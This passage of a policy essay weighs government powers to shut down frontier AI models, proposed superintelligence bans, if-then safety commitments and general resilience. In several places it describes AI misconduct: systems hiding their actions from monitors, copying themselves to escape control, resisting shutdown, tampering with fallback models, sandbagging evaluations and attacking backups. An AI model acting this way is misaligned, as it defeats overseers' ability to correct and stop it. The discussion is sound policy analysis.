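The reply is correct about AI as a whole, which runs on huge numbers of computers in many countries, but it is a weaker argument against a power to shut down one named model. Ministers could order a company to stop running a model in British data centres or to cut off British customers. They could not use British law to stop the same model running in Virginia, so in a loss-of-control emergency they would depend on American officials or the company itself.

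The US government did not need the consent of Britain or other countries when its June order cut off their citizens, businesses and public services from a model. Other governments therefore need a plan for suddenly losing an American model, even if they never create a shutdown power of their own.

### Can the order reach the model?

A shutdown order cannot disable downloaded copies of an open-weight model. In *The Wrong Lever*, the newsletter writer adakonig argues that a switch works only on models whose operators comply. Shutting those models down may push customers towards the others. CEPA, a policy institute, says the June order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

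The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether a developer that only publishes its model for download would count as offering it to others. Open-weight models are a good reason not to rely on a shutdown power alone, but they don't make the power useless. A dangerous model may exist only on its developer's servers, and officials could need to stop it there in the hours after an accident. Similarly, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading abroad, but that the United States can regulate it at home without stifling competition.

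Officials could also disable the chips that a model runs on, instead of the model itself. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop any model on those chips, including a downloaded one. Existing chips without the feature would keep working, so the method would take years to become effective. It would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power.

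### What happens to the people who depend on it?

A hospital might use a frontier model to read scans or schedule surgery. If officials shut the model down without warning, patients could suffer even though the hospital had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses.

The drafters anticipated some of this. When writing rules for companies, the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether users could be moved to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed online, so many customers could use those instead. But an older model would not be a safe substitute if it had the same fault or if the newer model had tampered with it.

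A shutdown would do less harm if essential services had a backup and practised using it, but the bill would not require this of hospitals. Hospitals need a way to work without the model anyway, because the company could lose power or go bankrupt.

### Could attackers use the switch?

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill, arguing that a compulsory shutdown mechanism would be dangerous because an enemy who gained control of it could disable a service that much of the economy relied on.

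The strength of this objection depends on how the shutdown power is designed. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would send an order to the company, and the company's own staff would carry it out with controls that any competent operator should have anyway. The government would have no direct control over data centres, so an attacker would have to break into the company or forge a convincing order. Officials could make forgery harder by agreeing in advance on how a company would verify an order, for instance by calling back a known number.

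Licensed chips would be riskier, since one stolen key or faulty update might stop a large share of the world's AI at once. Switches that each control fewer systems limit the damage. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. An attacker who took over one customer's controls could not use them to shut down other customers' agents.

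### Could a government abuse the power?

The June order came during a political quarrel. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the designation was probably unlawful retaliation. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order.

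None of this proves that the order was a punishment. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests that they were not concerned only about Anthropic. But without a public standard, outsiders could not tell a real emergency from a punishment. The Cato Institute similarly argues that under the rule of law, people should be able to find out the rules and adjust their behaviour before the government enforces them, and that Anthropic had no chance to do either.

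Supporters of legislation can point out that the government acted in June without any new law, and that refusing to write one would leave ministers free to use export controls or private pressure again. This argument is persuasive only if the new law replaces those methods. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a power with conditions but leave the export rules unchanged, so an administration that disliked the conditions could send another letter. Anthropic's draft addresses this by barring every other method. But if the court were slow or mistaken, no other official could legally suspend the model.

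The threat of a shutdown can also affect a company even if officials never order one. Bove observes that the possibility of another shutdown could have overshadowed Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reason to please the government on unrelated matters, and courts would have no order to review.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Every AI model has flaws, and researchers will keep finding them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* therefore asks whether officials could now shut down an American AI company whenever somebody reports a flaw. Anthropic thought applying the June standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models.

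A wrong shutdown is costly, but officials should still expect most of their justified shutdowns to be false alarms. Suppose closing a model for 18 days would cost $1 billion and prevent half the damage from a possible $100 billion disaster. The order would be worth giving if the chance of disaster were above 2%. If the chance were only slightly higher than that, the order would look unnecessary in hindsight in nearly 49 cases out of 50. A court that blocked a model only when disaster was more likely than not would therefore refuse many orders worth making. A minister who had to defend the first few dozen orders might also stop giving them.

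A shorter order would be easier to justify. At the same daily rate, a two-day pause would cost about $110 million. It would be worth ordering if the chance that the danger was real were about 1 in 450, provided that investigators could find out within the two days and officials could extend the pause if the danger was real.

A shared way to judge severity would also help. After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first because weaker models could do the same work. The companies should not have the final say over a scale that determines when the government may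 act against them, but officials could adopt or amend this one far more quickly than they could invent their own.

### Would the order come too late?

A capable AI system might copy itself elsewhere before anyone could sign a shutdown order. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which argues for shutdown powers, warns that delays could arise even between companies, since a developer that noticed a serious problem in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

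Some delay is likely under the AI Kill Switch Act, because companies would have 15 days to report and the secretary would have to consult two other senior officials before acting. The bill directs the secretary to consider requiring companies to be ready to slow or restrict a system on evidence of a "credible risk", but the secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident had happened.

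This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a system that hides its actions from a monitor has already caused a covered incident, perhaps long before it harms anyone. The June order shows that officials and a company can act within hours when they have the information and the model is on the company's servers. The simplest improvement would be to cut the reporting deadline for signs of resistance or escape from 15 days to a few hours and apply it to unreleased models too.

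Courts can also act quickly, since judges can issue temporary orders on the day of a request, but they need evidence to do so. If officials first had to work out which computers a system was using and then prove an imminent catastrophe, the system might be gone before the hearing. Anthropic's threshold would be much better suited to deciding whether to allow a planned release than to stopping an AI system that is already escaping.

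### Time limits, courts and smaller steps

Neither the June order nor the AI Kill Switch Act includes an expiry date. The Commerce Department chose when to withdraw its letter, and under the Act a company could lose its request for reconsideration because an official never answered it. The appeals court could intervene, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The company would lose customers while it waited, which gives the government leverage even if its case is weak.

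Making shutdown orders expire automatically would reverse the burden of proof. The secretary could order a pause of, for example, three days on reasonable suspicion, but would have to persuade a judge to extend it. The standard of proof could rise with the length and breadth of the order. Officials would then need little evidence to isolate one computer cluster overnight, but far more to shut down a model used by hundreds of millions of people. This would keep most of the Act's speed and most of the protection in Anthropic's draft. The weakness is that a system able to conceal its behavior might do nothing suspicious for three days, so a judge would need the power to extend the pause on evidence of concealment alone.

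Graduated orders also matter because officials who have only one drastic remedy may use it too readily or not at all. The Act offers a good range of options: slow the system down, remove one ability, suspend certain users, go back to an earlier version, and shut everything off only if the rest would fail. In June the government could have asked for a filter against the Amazon technique while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running. By Sacks's account, it did ask for a fix first but had no legal way to require one, so when the company refused, the government sent a letter that turned off the model worldwide.

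## Should governments restrict AI before any disaster?

A shutdown order works only if officials learn of the danger in time and someone can still carry out the order. The case for restricting development in advance rests on disasters that meet neither condition. If an AI system had killed everyone or taken permanent control, no emergency plan could help, so the only useful policy would have been to stop people from building it.

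Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and half of the possible catastrophes are beyond recovery. Even a perfect response plan would leave a 5% chance of permanent disaster. If only 1 in 100 were beyond recovery, the same plan would leave a 0.1% chance, and the case for halting the technology would be much weaker.

The argument therefore assumes that people would get no usable warning, could not recover afterwards, and could enforce restraint beforehand.

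The assumption about warnings requires only that a warning might not come. MIRI's *Summary* points out that nothing guarantees one before a calamity. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced bills, but the US government did not pause AI development. A more harmful incident might have drawn a stronger response.

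RAND's researchers and their critics disagreed about whether people could recover. The most doubtful assumption at present is that a halt could be enforced, and in the worked decision table a halt was never the best policy if others built the AI anyway.

### What the proposals would forbid

MIRI wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe how governments could get there:

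1. **Build an "off switch".** This means the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop AI development worldwide, which is far more than a power to shut down one company's model. Governments would track advanced chips, restrict the publication of methods for training powerful AI with fewer chips, and steer leading researchers towards safer work.
2. **Pause.** Governments might do this after a disaster or without waiting for one. The United States could start alone if it was confident that other countries' AI was not yet dangerous, but MIRI thinks a joint pause would be safer.
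3. **Halt for the long term.** The moratorium would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. Specialised AI for biology and medicine could probably continue.

Barnett and Scher compare this course with three others. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence first. Under a "light touch", governments mostly leave the companies alone. Under a "threat of sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to damage rival projects.

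| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other permanent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the first row describes a halt that works. If one major country secretly ignored the halt, the risks could be closer to those of a race. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement and is not a complete strategy.

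MIRI's case for the off switch is stronger than its case for the halt, because people who doubt that a halt is necessary may still want governments to be able to order one. But an institution able to stop AI development everywhere could also decide who was allowed to continue. MIRI thinks the danger of tyranny would be relatively low if many countries built the off switch together.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to start with a ban in the United States, and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25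 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released before they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare this to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

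With penalties like these, the definitions matter. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives this objection some basis, because it lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands as grounds for a ban and also describes present-day AI as escaping its developers' control.

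The bill as introduced is narrower than the early summary, which covered systems that merely matched people across a "broad range" of tasks. It is still hard to apply, because an AI system might prove theorems that no mathematician could and yet do poorly at ordinary office work. To decide whether such a system beat people at most tasks, officials would need a list of tasks and a way to score them.

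The condition for ending the pause also gives the executive wide discretion. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who disliked it could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. An expiry date that Congress could vote to extend would be harder to manipulate.

Support for restrictions crosses party lines. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term, both called for stronger oversight of AI at a meeting in Washington in September. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Bannon wanted the president to act without waiting for Congress.

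In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

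The government opposes the bill, and backbench bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centres and energy and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

The copyright argument is weak. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) says Narayan overstated the law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Copyright law also has nothing to do with whether a system is dangerous. Narayan's point about infrastructure is better, since a British ban would stop few projects now. The ban's main value would be diplomatic, because Britain could more credibly ask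 other countries to accept a rule it had already adopted.

### Promising to stop if a danger sign appears

If-then commitments offer a middle course between halting AI development now and leaving it unrestricted. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent customers from easily getting that help. A credible commitment needs a trigger, a protective measure, and an outside party to check both.

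A commitment is attractive because it restricts very little until the danger sign appears. People who think the danger is remote should expect the restriction never to take effect, so they have less reason to oppose it. But the approach relies on a usable warning, which supporters of an immediate halt do not expect. MIRI adds that models may deliberately underperform in tests, in which case the trigger could fail when it was most needed.

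Most commitments so far come from companies. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 METR count of twelve published safety policies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The measures vary in strength. As Bengio and colleagues describe its policy, Amazon will not release a model that reaches a critical threshold unless it has appropriate safeguards, which leaves the company free to keep developing the model.

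The thresholds vary too. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues found three different approaches at the leading American companies:

- **OpenAI** looks at what a model can do. Its "High" level includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and its "Critical" level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- **Google DeepMind** looks at how much extra harm a model is likely to cause.
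- **Anthropic** has had no cyber threshold since February 2026. An earlier policy had put off setting one, and the new policy dropped the category, although the company still tests for such abilities.

The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Outsiders often cannot check either result, because companies rely on their own private tests.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, of which AI has added $200 million.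 The estimate also depends on how the developer releases the model, since downloadable models can do more harm than models available only through the developer's service.

This would make companies easier to compare, but the inputs are still uncertain. The researchers describe their cyber figures as illustrative and found too little evidence to set a number for biological risks. For AI that automates AI research, they would instead watch for progress that departs sharply from its previous trend.

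Many companies also compare a new model with the AI already available rather than with a world without AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 10% over the previous one, and companies accepted each increase, the risk would end up about 2.6 times its starting level.

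### What happened when the promises became costly

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its new policy made a slowdown conditional on what its rivals do, because the total risk depends on every developer. Google DeepMind also says its measures will protect society effectively only if others provide similar protection.

A company has a good argument for not stopping alone, since it would lose customers and influence while the danger from its less careful rivals remained. But every company can make the same argument, and if each waits for the others to stop, they may all carry on. A law that applied to all of them would remove much of this excuse, at least within one country.

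It is also unclear who decides whether a danger sign has appeared. In an August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Sanders claimed that AI had reached the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. The companies did not pause. Sanders may have been right that AI was dangerous, but OpenAI's promise refers to particular abilities, and his claim does not establish that a model has them. The companies are hardly neutral judges either, because they would lose money by stopping.

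### Could the companies agree on a limit?

By the autumn, some AI executives were calling for joint restraint. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to "pace" AI development, while some members of Congress demanded tougher measures, including a ban on superintelligence. State legislators who had written the first American AI safety laws asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The Office of Sen. Scott Wiener stressed that the agreement would not replace laws or treaties.

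On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

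This is an if-then commitment with a shared trigger, so it could overcome Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. But the limit is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate it easily, and the result is harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a model shows "signs of dangerous autonomy".

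Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He said a perplexity limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company at the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking, for instance, without making it better at predicting text.

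Kaplan's criticism is a strong reason not to rely on perplexity alone. A better agreement might combine perplexity with limits on computing power and tests of particular abilities. Outsiders would run these tests and keep them secret until then. Developers could still game some of these measures, but gaming all of them would be harder. Competition law may restrict what rival companies can agree to, so governments might have to authorise the agreement even if they did not write it.

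### Would rivals race ahead?

The most common objection to restrictions is that other countries would ignore them. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. Senator Mark Warner called the idea "idiocy" because it would give China an advantage, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026).

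This is a serious problem for any restriction one country adopts alone. If an American pause lasted longer than America's lead, other countries would move ahead, and they might be less careful. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, and the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. But its domestic pause would begin whether or not China agreed. Congress could instead pass a pause that took effect only once China had accepted equivalent limits and inspectors could check them. That would give the United States something to offer in negotiations, but it would also let China delay the pause.

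MIRI replies that winning the race would not help if the winner could not control the AI systems it had built, because those systems would end up with the power. This argument is persuasive to people who expect control to fail. People who think developers will probably keep control and mainly fear a rival's military will still see a reason to race. A treaty between the two countries could appeal to both groups, but a pause in only one country would not.

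The Cato Institute (2026) raises a similar objection about criminals. Attackers can make up for weaker models with more work, so Cato wants defenders to have the most capable ones. It therefore treats the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to improve testing, not to pause development. A pause on new models need not take existing ones away from defenders, so it would do them little harm at first. The harm would grow if attackers found better ways to use the models they had, or if developers in other countries released stronger ones.

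### Could anyone check?

Verification relies mainly on frontier training's need for thousands of specialised chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 would reach the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days, while a hidden cluster of 100 would need about eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large clusters and leave ordinary computers alone.

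This advantage may not last. If better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, 1,000 chips could train it in 29 days without crossing the threshold. MIRI therefore wants to restrict the publication of some research, which would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips and would intrude more on scientific freedom. MIRI also warns that controlling chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act.

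Barnett and Scher list open research questions about many of the necessary tools, such as which computers governments would need to monitor and how to detect violations on the computers they already know about. So nobody can yet promise that a global halt would hold. That is a reason to develop and test the tools now, because governments that wait until they want a halt may be unable to verify one.

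### What about the benefits?

A halt would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and Barnett and Scher count slower benefits among its disadvantages. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders, in a Senate speech after the November elections, accepted that the fears might prove misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." That is the strong precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection to it applies because a halt could also harm people, such as patients who miss a treatment it delays.

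MIRI proposes to keep allowing specialised AI. A threshold based only on computing power would not do this reliably, because one set at 10^25 operations would also restrict medical models trained with more than that. Exempting medical models would help, but it would give developers a reason to describe general systems as medical ones. The economic cost would depend above all on how long the restriction lasted, and a six-month pause would cost far less than a moratorium of several decades.

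### Could enforcement start a war?

Countries might try to stop one another without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on model training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance through AI.

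Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states are already in roughly this position, and suggest ways to make it less dangerous. For example, governments could make clear in advance which projects would provoke a response and how that response would escalate, and they could build data centres far from cities.

Deterrence needs less trust than a treaty, but each side must be able to see what the other is doing. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to watch the project and sabotage it. A government that misread an ordinary commercial project as a bid for dominance could start a war. Companies pursuing profit might also build a system capable of escaping control, even if no state sought an advantage that would alarm its rivals.

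Countries could fight over AI even without a treaty, so the danger of conflict is not a decisive objection to one. But Barnett and Scher's "low" rating for the risk of war under a halt seems optimistic. A treaty would have to deal with countries that cheated or never joined, and the final threat against them might be the same sabotage. It could at least provide for inspections, formal complaints and cuts in chip supplies before any use of force.

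MIRI cites nuclear arms treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as precedents for limiting dangerous technology. The naval treaty restricted battleships for about fourteen years, until Japan withdrew. Battleships are much harder to hide than computer chips, and navies did not have to worry that a rival's next ships would be impossible to control.

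## Would general resilience be a better investment?

A halt would be hardest to enforce if powerful AI became cheap to build. Some researchers expect this, and would rather governments spend money on making hospitals, power grids and computer networks harder to damage and quicker to repair. This is the strongest alternative to planning around particular AI catastrophes, because a government could adopt it without deciding how likely those catastrophes are.

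The best-known advocates of general resilience are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who think estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but left people in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they expect even a "normal" technology to have effects nobody can foresee, which is partly why they want institutions that can cope with surprises.

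### Why AI might spread slowly

A laboratory can greatly improve a model in a few months without changing how a hospital works. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, the hospital has to buy it, and the staff have to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these later steps to take decades.

One reason is that mistakes can do serious harm where AI could matter most. The health software company Epic had a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection.

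Organisations also change slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Some skills also require practice in the real world. The AI system AlphaZero learned board games within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

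The economic part of this forecast has held up fairly well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that American growth was still ordinary and unemployment still below 5%. But they acknowledge that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, since an attacker can use a new model without waiting for businesses to reorganize around it. Their answer to misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well governments prepare the defenders.

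### Why not keep AI in a few hands?

Governments could try to limit access to powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, and their main objection is that it would not last. The methods for building AI are widely known and the cost keeps falling, so its spread is harder to control than that of nuclear weapons, where inspectors can watch for enriched uranium. They think restrictions can stop a dangerous ability from spreading widely for at most a few months. If someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a country that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

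Concentration also creates dangers. If most products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outsiders could study the models for safety problems, and whoever controlled the models would gain power over everyone else.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about liberty. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary", and harder to justify, if it restricts people because of a harm that has not happened, burdens people who would not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5, issued three weeks after they published this test, arguably met all three conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's earlier attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. Officials and courts eventually undid the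 restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example is a fair warning about overreach, though nobody feared that encryption software would escape its makers' control, as some people fear AI will.

A delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders spend it fixing their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and regard early testing of new models as a fairly modest intervention.

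### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already set out a way to find such defences. It describes a chain of events in which developers create an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three, once the ability exists.

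| Step | Aim | Example for a cyberattack on essential services |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make the dangerous use harder or riskier | Detect intruders early and help other countries prosecute them |
| Defend | Stop the use from causing the initial harm | Use AI to find and patch flaws, and share information about attacks |
| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

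Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues want governments both to restrict AI and to prepare for its effects, but they expect restrictions to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

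Narayanan and Kapoor sort their own proposals into four groups:

1. Protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
2. Build knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to be more open.
3. Prepare for particular dangers with early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.
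4. Spread AI more widely through competition and open models, with several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They admit that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue the fourth group cautiously. Advocates of worst-case planning could accept almost everything in the second and third groups, so the sharpest disagreement is over the fourth.

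By May 2026 the list was more concrete. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also wanted rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they proposed better screening of synthetic DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

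They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It needs legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together for years, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order. This is a serious practical weakness in their proposal, because a programme that depends on unusually competent government may never happen, especially as voters tend not to reward preparation.

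### When one safeguard makes another danger worse

Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, reaches similar conclusions by imagining that AI has turned out very badly and asking why. Barak has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but wrote the July essay in a personal capacity. His possible causes are catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a small group seizing power, a shift in world power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures combine. He thinks the "hot mess" is the most likely.

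Tightly restricting access to advanced models might prevent misuse, but it would also help a small group seize power. Wide access reduces that danger but might make misuse easier. Barak therefore wants restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, so he would put at least as much effort into equipping them as into blocking attackers. He is less sure of this for biological weapons, where he would use models' refusals to answer dangerous questions to buy time for better vaccines, protective equipment and DNA screening.

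His rule works well for dangers officials can test for, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen. It is harder to apply to a system that might hide its abilities, because a danger can exist before anyone knows how to measure it.

Barak's "hot mess" story also gives a reason to plan. In one version, terrorists use AI in an attack that falls short of catastrophe, the US government panics and restricts all new models, and China begins a secret race that ends in war. A government that had already decided how to respond to such an attack would be less likely to panic. Barak makes the same point about job losses, where he expects people to make better policy if they consider responses in advance than if they act in a backlash.

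### What general measures would leave undone

A government can sort its options by asking which ones it would want even if AI never caused a disaster.

| Measure | Other reasons to have it | What it would leave undone in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power and payment systems | Storms, equipment failures, ordinary cyberattacks | Finding and stopping the system that caused the outage |
| Disease surveillance | Natural outbreaks | Stopping someone from using AI to design another pathogen |
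| Fast software patching | Criminal hackers | Removing an AI system that is already inside a network |
| Independent incident investigators | Failures in transport, energy and health care | Interpreting an AI agent's records without specialist help |

Most of the gaps in the last column need AI-specific planning, because preparing for floods or pandemics would not give governments a reason to fill them. For example, officials would need a way to trace a system across cloud companies and check for hidden copies. They would also need a shared way to describe how serious the situation was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* contains one candidate, a scale of five warning levels for loss of control that starts at 0 for normal conditions. It puts recent incidents at level 2.

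Suppose, using invented figures, that backup systems cost $1 billion and prevent $1.2 billion of losses from ordinary outages. They are worth buying whatever the risk from AI. Suppose also that a $50 million team that can trace runaway AI systems would prevent no ordinary losses, but would prevent $100 billion of damage in an AI emergency. The team is worth its cost if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 2,000. Since it adds only 5% to the cost of the backups, a government that can afford them has little reason to choose between the two.

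Even general measures can do harm if people rush them. In November 2026, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a rise in cyber incidents that organisations mostly said were not attacks. Some said their systems had crashed because they had to install patches quickly. Advances in AI may make such haste more common. Two weeks later, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that three US government bodies and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Replacing old encryption would protect against many attackers, but a government can't assume it will have ten years without a crisis to do it.

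### An opponent that adapts

Resilience works best against temporary shocks. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can get through a two-day storm, but an attacker who knows about the generator can keep the power off until the fuel runs out. An AI system trying to stay in control might also attack the backups. Resilience would still give people time, but someone would have to use it to stop the system.

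Some harms also leave nobody able to repair them. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI could do permanent damage before institutions have adapted. One example is a gradual loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI until people can no longer supervise them. They suggest, among other remedies, that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, but this works only while the agencies still have the power to do it.

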